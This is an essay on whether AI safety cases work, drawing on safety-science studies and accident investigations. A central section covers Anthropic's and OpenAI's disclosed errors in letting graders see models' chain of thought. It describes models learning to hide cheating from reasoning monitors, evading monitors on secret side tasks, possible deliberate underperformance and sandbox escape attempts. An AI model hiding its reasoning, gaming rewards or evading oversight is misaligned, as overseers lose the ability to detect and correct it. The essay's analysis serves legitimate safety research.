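| Physical | Changes the equipment or surroundings to reduce danger | Insulation around a hot duct | A sandbox without live internet access |

A safety case mainly serves to demonstrate that a system is safe. It prevents accidents only if it leads to further action, usually a physical change or a decision not to go ahead. An extinguisher in the bay or a halt to mid-air refuelling might have saved the Nimrod's crew, but four years of work on the safety case led to neither.

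Rae and Provan still see a use for the other three kinds. Without them, an organisation could not convince regulators, customers or its own staff that it was doing enough, and it would have to stop operating. This explains why sensible people keep doing safety work whose effect on accidents nobody has measured. It also means that a safety case can get a model released without improving safety.

The sociologist Lee Clarke described an extreme form of this in *Mission Improbable* (1999), a study of plans for events such as huge oil spills and nuclear war. He called these plans "fantasy documents". Plans can guide action when planners have relevant experience, but when planners have almost none, the plans mostly reassure people that somebody is in control. Planners often make them plausible by comparing the unfamiliar event with a familiar one, for example by treating evacuating cities before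 a nuclear attack like evacuating them before a hurricane. Clarke didn't think the planners were usually lying, and many believed their own plans.

AI developers have never experienced most of the catastrophes their safety cases concern, so they risk writing fantasy documents. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers claim the experience of other industries without using those industries' methods, which is close to Clarke's point about comparisons. But a safety case can be partly fantasy and partly sound. Even if there is little evidence for its estimate of how often a model would cause a disaster, its log of the model's attempts to escape from a sandbox can be good evidence about that sandbox.

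Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae argue in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) that written plans and assessments can make an organisation less safe when people write about a risk instead of removing it. Something like this happened on the Nimrod, where BAE Systems marked many open hazards with a vague recommendation for "further work". Such an entry suggests that somebody is dealing with the hazard, so the next reader may be less worried than if the space had been blank.

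### Studies of safety work

For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months to find out what they do. A researcher also spent more than 240 hours observing work inside an organisation. The team asked what each task was for and sorted the answers into the four kinds of safety work.

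The professionals spent their time mainly on administrative, demonstrated and social work. They often couldn't state an objective for a task, and line managers' aims took priority over their advice when the two conflicted. They made little use of safety research. The team reported that these professionals did no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers.

That last finding is less damning than it sounds, because in many organisations engineers and supervisors, rather than safety staff, install guards and repair machines. The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the work into categories that two of them had devised. These professionals also dealt with worker safety, whereas a safety case concerns the design of a system. But the monthly interviews are a strength, since they let the team ask about particular tasks while people still remembered them. The study makes it plausible that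 a company could employ many safety staff and still have nobody whose main job is to remove hazards.

Researchers at York have begun to study engineers who assure the safety of complex systems. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, argue that comparing work as imagined with work as done leaves out an important step. They distinguish three things:

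1. Practice as desired is what would achieve the safety objectives of the people responsible for a project.
2. Practice as required is what standards and procedures tell engineers to do.
3. Practice as observed is what engineers do.

Engineers may depart from the requirements, but the requirements may themselves be a poor route to safety. If so, a checklist that makes everyone follow them more closely won't help. The paper mainly contributes a method for modelling what is required, what engineers do and what would achieve safety, and for finding where these differ. It uses military software safety as its example and does not measure how common each kind of difference is.

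Both gaps appear in the Nimrod case. QinetiQ broke the rules when it approved work it had not read, and stricter enforcement could have prevented that. But Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old aircraft generally assessed the original design and ignored decades of wear, so an engineer could have followed the procedure perfectly and still missed a leaking fuel coupling.

Osborne and colleagues also note that the techniques in a major international safety standard come from its committee members' experience rather than from data. When a project that follows the standard turns out well, nobody knows whether to credit the standard or engineers who "cared enough to deliver" a safe design. Similarly, if a developer has excellent safety cases and a good safety record, careful engineers may be the reason for both.

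### What the defenders reply

Many of the harshest descriptions of bad safety cases come from advocates of safety cases. Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN at York, listed seven traps in a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends. He thought the biggest was treating the document, rather than a compelling argument, as the goal. Another was the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers argue that a flaw is acceptable because redesigning the system would cost too much. Kelly also warned that a safety case needs one person able to build it and another able to challenge it, and that the second is often missing.

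The main argument for writing a safety case is that making the reasoning explicit exposes its weaknesses. People can feel that an aircraft is safe without noticing that they have no evidence for it, but they will notice if they have to write "the risk of fire from the hot duct is acceptable" and attach the evidence. BAE's hazard list partly served this purpose by marking H73 as open, and the failure came when people approved the list anyway.

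However, an author can easily avoid this discipline. Kelly gives the example of a GSN diagram that claims "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to a log. The diagram is complete and every box has support, but the situation in the log is messier. Writing the argument down therefore helps only if the author gives each serious hazard its own claim. Kelly and Ibrahim Habli also warned that a diagram can create "an illusion of truth", and Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts several yards long.

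Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the objections because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers produce a safety case only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Robert Alexander is also one of the two researchers who described probative blindness, so the critics and defenders overlap.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have tried to counter the bias with a version of the method called Assurance 2.0, which requires authors to look for defeaters and record how each was resolved. They also want authors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Asking this would also catch probative blindness, because a reviewer who passes everything is just as likely to pass a dangerous system as a safe one.

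Psychologists have some evidence that such a search works. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people studies for and against the death penalty. They told some participants to be fair, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. The second group was less biased. The participants were students with no product to release, so the effect could be smaller at a company preparing a launch.

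Who looks for the defeaters also matters. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. An author who adds a few defeaters to her own safety case is like the devil's advocate, and may choose ones she already knows how to answer. A developer would do better to ask an engineer who opposes the release to write them.

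A safety case can also improve a design if engineers start it early enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe how this might work for a system with a specific purpose. Engineers identify the harms the system could cause, decide how dependable it needs to be, and choose a structure that can be that dependable. Since nobody knows exactly how an AI model works, they would treat it as an untrusted component and have something outside the model check what it does. If engineers can't complete the safety argument without such a check, they have a reason to build one.

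Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that aligning opaque models is intractable and that much more general AI is a long way off. Many AI researchers would dispute both claims, but the advice about outside checks doesn't depend on them. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list all its uses in advance and some of the dangers come from what the model does well.

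### Is there evidence that safety cases prevent accidents?

There is hardly any evidence either way. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, found "little to no work" on whether safety cases lead to safer systems. They note that the journal *Safety Science* first mentioned safety cases in 1996, when industry was already using them widely. Researchers then spent twenty years refining the notation and the guidance. A 2016 review of several industries still called for research on whether safety cases were effective.

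Research on improvements to safety cases has the same weakness. Some researchers have proposed methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in an argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* points out that these researchers usually support their methods with an example that gives a plausible answer, and seldom with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

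The critics have not shown that their own methods do better. Rae and colleagues make much the same complaint about STAMP, the accident model that Leveson introduced in 2004. They say that many people have applied it but that its theory has not advanced since. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe that nobody has shown whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. The critical studies are also less independent of one another than they look, because Rae wrote or co-wrote nearly all the studies of safety work described above.

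Major accidents are too rare for accident counts to show whether safety cases make systems safer. Suppose 100 oil platforms use safety cases and another 100 don't. Each platform without a safety case has a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident per year, and safety cases halve that risk. Over 20 years, we would expect two accidents in the group without safety cases and one in the group with them. But the group without them would have about a 41% chance of having no more than one accident, so comparing the two counts would prove very little.

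A rough calculation gives the number of accidents needed. If λ is the expected number in the group without safety cases, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard, when:

√2 × (√λ − √(λ/2)) = 2.8, so λ ≈ 46.

At one accident every ten years, that would take about 460 years.

The comparison is even harder in real industries because they don't adopt safety cases at random. Britain required them offshore after Piper Alpha, and at around the same time it moved responsibility for offshore safety to a new regulator and made companies improve their platforms. If accidents then became less common, the safety cases might have caused all of the drop or none of it. Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next few years would probably look better even if they had done nothing.

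AI developers also have the problem that each new model differs from the last. If a company wrote safety cases and went three years without a serious incident, that record would cover several different systems, each for only a short time. A run of incidents wouldn't settle the question either, because more capable models might have caused even more incidents without the safety cases.

Researchers can still study the steps by which a safety case is supposed to prevent accidents. They could plant known errors in a set of safety cases and measure how many the reviewers find, or compare reviewers who read an argument as a diagram with reviewers who read it as prose. They could also watch a team write a safety case and count the design changes that result. Such studies would take months instead of centuries. A design change does not always make a system safer, but a team that spends years on a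 safety case and changes nothing should have to justify the work.

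## What happened when developers' statements about training proved wrong?

Outsiders can rarely check what a developer writes about its own training, so developers themselves find and disclose most of the errors that become public. The best-documented examples concern the claim that graders did not see the model's chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep this reasoning text from their graders, and in 2026 both disclosed that they had partly failed.

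### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Developers monitor a model's reasoning because it often reveals what the model is about to do. In a 2025 study, OpenAI gave a model partly written programs and told it to make all the tests pass. A second model, which read the first one's reasoning along with its actions, was very good at flagging attempts to cheat the tests, and much better than a monitor that saw only the actions and outputs. But when the researchers penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often cheated anyway.

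Suppose a model filling in a spreadsheet writes in its reasoning that the formula is too hard, so it will type in the expected total instead. A grader that sees only the spreadsheet may give this full marks, while one that also reads the reasoning will probably give it a low score. The model can then raise its score either by working out the formula or by typing in the total again without mentioning it. If it learns to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning, the developer loses the evidence of the cheating.

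A developer that finds nothing alarming in a model's reasoning can be more reassured if its graders never saw that reasoning. Any safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning needs the premise that graders never saw it, even if the safety case states this in only one sentence.

### Anthropic's statements, from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, it had apparently not decided whether to exclude the model's reasoning from scoring, and some of it was included. The engineers therefore had no clear plan to follow or depart from. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped clear up the confusion later that year.

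On 5 December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card explicitly stating that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. This may well be true, since Anthropic has not named Opus 4.5 among the models affected by its later errors. But the practice was fairly new, and Anthropic has since acknowledged that parts of its training process for earlier models could in principle have penalised unwanted content in their reasoning.

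The first exception came with the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring take the model's reasoning into account on fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number fell late in training. This was a good disclosure because it gave the size of the error, the tasks affected and the timing.

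A few days later, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* examined whether the same model might covertly undermine the company's work. It stated that Anthropic does not train models in ways that would directly encourage them to make their reasoning look a particular way, without repeating the exception the company had just published. The statement was wrong about what happened to this model, which is what readers of a risk report want to know. It was arguably accurate about how Anthropic designs its training, since the exception was an accident.

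Anthropic probably did not realise how wrong its statement was. On 7 April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had offered only to selected customers. In about 8% of RL episodes, the scoring code had access to the model's reasoning. The affected environments belonged to three task areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also changed its general statement to say that it does "not generally" train models in ways that would directly encourage a particular kind of reasoning.

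The February system card is hard to classify. Its figure of under 0.01% was presumably correct for the error it described, but most readers would have taken it as the total, which was higher. If nobody at Anthropic had found the larger error yet, the card could not have described it, and the figure was a good-faith misstatement rather than an omission.

In the April document, Anthropic gave the 8% figure for Mythos Preview but no share for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, later applied the 8% to all three models. That may be right, but Anthropic had not published it. Anthropic marked a cut at this point in the text, made to protect its intellectual property, so the missing figures may be in the part it removed. Marking the cut was better than leaving it unmarked, because readers at least know that something was removed and can ask about it.

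The correction was also easy to miss, because Anthropic disclosed the 8% error in a report on a different model, where a customer using Opus 4.6 would have had little reason to look. Anthropic did revise the Opus 4.6 system card itself on four dates up to 6 March, and in one revision it lowered a test score from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more instances of cheating.

Knowing that graders had seen some of Opus 4.6's reasoning would have changed how a reader interpreted one of the February results. Anthropic had told its models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic treated the new model's higher success at evading the monitor as a real gain in its ability to secretly sabotage work. It suggested that training on older models' reasoning might partly explain why its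 models did not always mention the side task. The graders' exposure to Opus 4.6's own reasoning is another possible explanation. Nobody has shown that it is the right one, but readers who knew about it would have had reason to be less confident that the model's reasoning was as revealing as before.

### OpenAI's error and the outside review

Researchers who criticised Anthropic's error praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided it. They pointed out that OpenAI's models often wrote quite openly about their intention to misbehave, and they had heard that OpenAI's staff worked hard to protect the chain of thought. These were sensible reasons to think OpenAI was doing better, but neither was evidence of whether its graders had seen the chain of thought. OpenAI then disclosed that some graders had read it during the training of several recent models.

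One of those researchers later contributed to an outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT means chain of thought). OpenAI had shown Redwood an early draft of its account. OpenAI had found the error after building software to detect this kind of grading and scanning its past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it had used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (records of complete attempts).

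OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage. It found no easily measurable difference in scores between graders that could see the reasoning and graders that could not. Its measure of how well a monitor can work out a model's behaviour from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no change in the measure. A rerun is stronger evidence than a steady score because it helps show what the model would have been like without the error.

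Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, but its reviewer pointed out that these results cannot rule out a small but damaging effect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning will sometimes disagree just because their instructions differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time and seeing the reasoning changes 1% of scores, the comparison could easily miss that change.

To show how a small effect might matter, the reviewer imagined a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories. The grader marks it down in those and nowhere else. The share of all trajectories involved would be:

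1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in a million.

(The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning its desire for power while still having it. OpenAI's measure could stay the same, because the rest of the model's reasoning would be as informative as before.

Whether 15 in a million is enough to teach a model anything depends on how many trajectories there were. The grader would have penalised such a remark 150 times in a run of ten million and 15,000 times in a run of a billion. OpenAI withheld the scale of its training as commercially sensitive, which is understandable, but readers cannot judge the size of the danger without it. The reviewer called it the most important fact missing from the account.

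OpenAI's partial answer was a set of experiments measuring how different amounts of training on visible reasoning changed a model's chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It is weaker evidence about rare confessions, which training might suppress at a different speed.

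Overall, the reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. They put the chance that the error had taught the models to suppress signs of dangerous goals at perhaps 3%. Both figures are one person's judgements.

The review also improved OpenAI's account. The draft lacked crucial information, so the reviewer struggled to evaluate key claims, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publication. Even so, the reviewer thought readers would need to trust OpenAI. The account looked very reasonable if they assumed that the missing facts supported its conclusion, but was "absolutely not convincing" if they assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure them.

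### How large a sample would have caught the errors?

A simple way to look for this fault is to pick episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received. If a fraction f of the episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that a sample of n episodes includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
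|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Anthropic would almost certainly have caught its larger error by checking a sample of 100. Outside critics guessed that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process to prevent such errors in a couple of weeks. A check after those two models were trained would have been too late for them, but it might have prevented the error in Mythos Preview.

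The calculation assumes that the person reading the sample knows what to look for. Someone asked to check whether the scores were fair might see the model's reasoning in the grader's input and not recognize it as an error, or might even think the extra information improved the grading. Whoever ordered the check would have to explain that the grader was not supposed to see the reasoning.

Nobody is likely to read 30,000 episodes, but an auditor may be able to read fewer by sampling each kind of request separately. Anthropic's smaller error affected one kind of request. If such requests made up 0.1% of all episodes and the error exposed the reasoning in a tenth of them, an auditor who sampled only those requests would need 29 episodes for a 95% chance of finding the error. The auditor wouldn't know in advance which kind to check, so would have to read 29 episodes of every kind. This would still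 be less reading than a random sample of all episodes if there were fewer than about 1,000 kinds.

Software can also change the reasoning in a recorded attempt, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score changes. This tests whether the grader had access to the reasoning and whether the reasoning affected the score.

The critics argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process as soon as it found the smaller error. This is reasonable, although Mythos Preview may already have been in training by then. An error that exposes reasoning to a grader in one episode in 10,000 is harmless in most respects, but it shows that such exposure can happen, and the obvious next step is to check where else it has.

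### Did the errors matter?

Anthropic can reply that its argument for the safety of Mythos Preview hardly depended on the claim. It had written in both February and April that it had little confidence in any leading model to give a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. The April report covers six ways the model could cause serious harm from inside the company. Anthropic rated monitoring and similar safeguards as only weak protection against four of them, including the possibility that the model would deliberately do poor work on safety research. For that risk, Anthropic relied more on having seen no sign that the model was inclined to do this, and on staff checking the model's work.

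One step in the argument was more vulnerable to the error. Anthropic had found no hidden dangerous goals, but a model good enough at keeping secrets might have concealed them. Anthropic thought this unlikely because Mythos Preview was poor at keeping secrets. However, graders that see a model's reasoning could train it to keep secrets better, and Anthropic acknowledged that the error might plausibly have had some such effect.

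However, Anthropic had also measured the ability directly. When Mythos Preview wrote long passages of reasoning during a secret side task, it completed the task undetected about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly 0% for earlier models. In another test, it could not reliably protect a password from an investigating model that tried to extract it over a long conversation. These results are evidence of what the model could do, regardless of what caused its abilities, so Anthropic's reply mostly succeeds.

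The tests may understate the model's ability to keep secrets. Anthropic had to put the secret in the model's instructions, and it may be harder for a model to avoid mentioning something it has just read than to hide a goal of its own. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model had performed badly on purpose, although it thought this unlikely. If the tests do understate this ability, an assurance that training had never rewarded secrecy would have been useful further evidence, but Anthropic could no longer give that assurance after the error.

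The error's effect also depends on how the graders used the reasoning they received. A program that only checks whether a file has the right contents will give the same score whatever the model's reasoning was. Much of the 8% may have been graded this way, since software can often check the results of computer tasks. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is, and it could well have influenced them. Anthropic did not say how many cases there were, and it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

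Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for secret codes in its reasoning. Researchers retrained the model's base version on the reasoning from 11,000 maths problems, once with the original text and once with a paraphrase. The two versions did about equally well on new problems, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. The test would not reveal a model that had learned to leave an embarrassing thought out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase would leave out the same thought. The researchers also used a version of the model from before the end of training, so they may have missed some of the late episodes in which the smaller error was concentrated.

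A model's reasoning can become misleading without anyone grading it, which is perhaps the best reason not to worry too much about these particular errors. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway during training. In one run with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, the model's reasoning did not match what it did. In a run without the penalty, the reasoning accurately reflected the model's cheating. Two runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that ordinary training choices can also affect whether a model's reasoning is misleading.

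A model can also pick up habits from its predecessors. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood's reviewer raised the same concern about OpenAI and thought these other influences might matter more than the accidental grading.

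This makes the accidental grading less important, but it also weakens the claim the developers were trying to protect. Even if no grader had seen Mythos Preview's reasoning, the model could have learned from its predecessors to leave things out of it. A safety case that relies on a model's reasoning should therefore also cover the models whose transcripts were used to train it.

The errors are more worrying as evidence of how well developers control their own training. Anthropic had tried to keep the reasoning out and failed in at least two separate ways, one of which affected three models. The company wrote that the errors in its processes reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". The errors are a reason to be somewhat less confident in similar statements, such as an assurance that no test questions leaked into the training data.

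It would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI are less careful than developers that have disclosed nothing, because a developer that never looks for such errors will have none to report. If readers punish the companies that look, fewer will look.

### Other mismatches

Three days after publishing the April report, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that a test of its RL training monitor had covered one key component, not the full system. That component had detected about 90% of the known reward hacks in the test often enough to rate them as severe. The full system might do better, since other parts could catch what this one missed, but the test did not measure that. Anthropic recorded the correction, which took only a few words, at the front of the report.

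Sometimes a developer and its critics agree on most of what the developer did but disagree about what it had promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and had therefore violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment at this level, such as a model deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

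OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. From its tests and its experts' judgment, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

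If the Midas Project was right, the framework falsely described what OpenAI would do. If OpenAI was right, the framework left out, or at least failed to make clear, a condition that the company's staff were applying. OpenAI's concession about the wording suggests that the framework was a poor guide for outsiders in either case.

OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had appeared earlier. The company clarified the rule in the same document that announced the model, so readers cannot tell whether staff had always understood it this way or adopted this reading when they needed it. An internal note dated before the tests could show which, but it would not prove that the tests for autonomy were good enough. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by rewriting the sentence in the framework before it knew which models the condition would exempt.

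## How do accident investigators reconstruct what engineers did?

Anthropic and OpenAI investigated their own training errors and chose what to publish about them. In the United States, an outside federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates air crashes. It can take the wreckage apart, question everyone involved and reconstruct the last minutes of a flight from its recordings. In *An Accident of History*, the historian of science Peter Galison uses NTSB reports to ask how well anyone can explain a past event when evidence and money are plentiful. He found that investigators could establish in great detail what happened and still have trouble deciding what caused it.

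### Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in heavy snow, barely climbed and hit a bridge over the Potomac. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board and four people on the bridge.

Investigators worked out the engines' speed from the noise on the cockpit recording. Each fan blade adds a pulse to the sound, so the frequency depends on the speed:

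pulses per second = number of blades × revolutions per minute / 60.

The engines had run at 80% to 84% of their maximum speed until about six seconds before the crash, while a normal take-off needs about 90%. The crew had set thrust to 2.04 on the main gauge, the correct value for take-off. This gauge shows the pressure at the engine's exhaust divided by the pressure at its inlet. If ice blocks the inlet probe, the gauge picks up a lower pressure from a nearby vent, so it reads too high. Boeing's engineers taped over the probe on a similar aircraft and set thrust to 2.04 on the gauge. When they removed the tape, the gauge read 1.70. The crew had therefore probably taken off with a gauge that read 20% too high.

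Investigators had to work to identify even a single word on the tape. When the first officer called out "anti-ice" during the checklist, the captain gave a one-word answer. Some investigators heard "on" and more heard "off", so they sent the tape to an FBI laboratory, which concluded that the answer was "off".

The causes were harder to establish. A mechanic had fitted the wrong nozzle to a de-icing truck, so the fluid contained 18% glycol instead of 30%. Ground staff had left the engine inlets uncovered while spraying. The aircraft then waited in a long queue while more snow settled on its wings. The NTSB discussed these factors but put the immediate responsibility on the captain for not abandoning the take-off when the first officer questioned the instruments, and for not calling for full power soon enough.

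Galison finds the same tension in every report he examines. Investigators trace the causes outwards to suppliers, regulators and training, then narrow them down to one decisive act or faulty part. They narrow them down because American law has required a "probable cause" since 1938, companies want to limit their liability, and one fault is easier to fix than a whole industry. Galison has no doubt that the resulting changes have saved lives. Readers of the NTSB's full report can also see the wider causes, which they could not see from its conclusion alone.

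The second tension is between following procedure and using judgement. The airline's manual told pilots how to recognise the failure of one engine, which they normally do by comparing it with the other, but on Flight 90 both gauges gave the same false reading. The first officer said "that's not right", then "maybe it is", and finally "I don't know", but the recording of his words cannot establish what he understood. Two textbook writers concluded that he had seen the danger but not insisted, and that the captain had dismissed his concern. Robert Buck, an experienced airline pilot, thought that the two men were trying to work out what was happening. Galison suggests that the first officer may simply have meant that he didn't know.

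In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all the flight controls. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, which no manual covered, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The NTSB commended the crew for improvising, because pilots in a simulator could not reliably land the aircraft. It also used a simulator when it investigated Flight 90, and blamed the captain because pilots in the simulator could have saved the flight. Simulator tests are good evidence of what an aircraft could have done, but weaker evidence of what a crew should have realised, because the pilots in the simulator presumably knew what was wrong.

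### What Vaughan found in the Challenger archives

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket had failed and let hot gas escape. A presidential commission found that engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to the launch the night before because they feared the effect of cold on the rings, but NASA's managers had gone ahead. O-rings had been coming back damaged from flights for years. The commission blamed "flawed decision making", and its report left the impression that managers under pressure had knowingly broken rules to keep to their schedule.

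The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose to study the Challenger launch because she at first believed it was a case of organisational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial violations and found that NASA's staff had followed the rules each time. She had relied too much on the first volume of the commission's report, a 250-page summary. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews, and nearly 60% of the people interviewed had never testified in public. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports her view that the hearings included too few working engineers.

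| Evidence | The commission's reading | Vaughan's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before each flight in the year before Challenger, a manager waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters | He ignored a rule against flying | The constraint required an extra review, and the waiver was a signed exception after that review |
| Engineering charts called O-ring damage an "acceptable risk" | NASA was playing "Russian roulette", in the words of one member, the physicist Richard Feynman | Charts for other parts used the same phrase, which came from a safety procedure written before the first flight |
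| In 1977 Leon Ray, who worked on the boosters at NASA, wrote a memo about their design | He called the design unacceptable | He wrote that making "no change" was unacceptable, then listed changes that would work |
| In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, warned of "catastrophe" | Managers ignored an alarming warning | "Catastrophe" was a formal category that covered more than 700 parts |

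Vaughan's reading of Boisjoly's memo is the least convincing of her corrections. Boisjoly opened the memo by saying that he wanted management to be fully aware of how serious the problem was, so he evidently meant more than a routine classification. Her other corrections rest on documents that NASA's staff wrote before the accident, so they could not have written them to excuse it.

She found that engineers and managers had repeated the same five steps over several years:

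1. Engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring after a flight and treated it as a possible sign of danger.
2. NASA formally acknowledged the increased risk.
3. Engineers analysed the damage.
4. Engineers and managers agreed that the risk was acceptable.
5. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, which made their decision a precedent.

When a later shuttle flight came back with slightly worse damage, engineers could compare it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". Some of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier risk assessments themselves.

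She gives several reasons why nobody stopped it. NASA had a small budget and a crowded launch schedule, and engineers were used to compromising between safety and cost. One manager told her he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster. Damage also appeared on only some flights, so a repair could seem to have worked. The safety reviews began with thick packs of charts and day-long arguments, but by the time a problem reached the top level, it took up two pages and ten minutes. Senior managers therefore knew about the damage but heard few of the doubts about it.

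These decisions followed the rules but were still unsound, and Vaughan herself describes an "incremental descent into poor judgment". Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. Even if all flights had carried the same risk, after 24 safe ones the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a shuttle would still have been about 12% per flight (1 − 0.05^(1/24)). Feynman was therefore right that earlier successes offered little reassurance, even if he misunderstood the paperwork.

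### Inside the Columbia investigation

On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers had turned them down. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes how she came to help write the official explanation of the Columbia shuttle accident. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, read her Challenger book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. She testified in April and later joined the staff. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* departs from the record by saying she was asked to sit on the investigation board itself.

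Investigators who start with a theory may find only what it predicts. This is less of a concern in Vaughan's case for two reasons. The investigators also studied problems that NASA had stopped flights to fix during the same years, so they could compare these with the foam. In April, Vaughan still saw no sign that schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about Columbia, and she changed her mind only when a field investigator found evidence that it had.

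Vaughan also saw how much the writing process shaped the final report. An early outline ranked the social causes by importance, and she persuaded the board to give them equal weight. When Gehman objected that "history is a scene setter, not a cause", she wrote a trial chapter showing how past budgets and decisions had affected later ones, and he accepted it. The writers had to cut about 1,000 pages of drafts to 250. In the last days before printing, while Vaughan and the lead author of another chapter were away, a board member reorganised that chapter, and it lost the link between NASA's organisation and its ineffective safety system. Readers of the finished report could not have known that a deadline had contributed to this omission.

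The board did not blame Linda Ham, the manager who had turned down the request for images. Its members and staff thought anyone else in her job would have done the same. Some politicians wanted an explanation that focused more on individuals. When a congressional committee questioned Vaughan, one person asked whether criminal charges were appropriate.

### Comparing work with the rulebook

The British sociologist Brian Wynne had already described the mistake that Vaughan found in the Challenger report. In a 1988 paper, *Unruly Technology*, he argued that engineers keep a system running by interpreting rules and improvising when the rules don't fit. He describes experts as "needing to make uncertain judgments in less than clearly structured situations" (quoted in Downer 2010, *Anatomy of a Disaster*), but the public imagines that they follow clear rules. After an accident, an inquiry compares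 what the engineers did with the rulebook and treats the departures it finds as the cause, although it would have found similar departures at a plant where nothing had gone wrong.

Suppose maintenance crews skip a certain check on 60% of nights, and the check has no effect on safety. Investigators will still find that the crew skipped it before 60% of crashes, and each time it will look like negligence. To learn whether the check matters, they also need to know how often crews skip it before flights that land safely.

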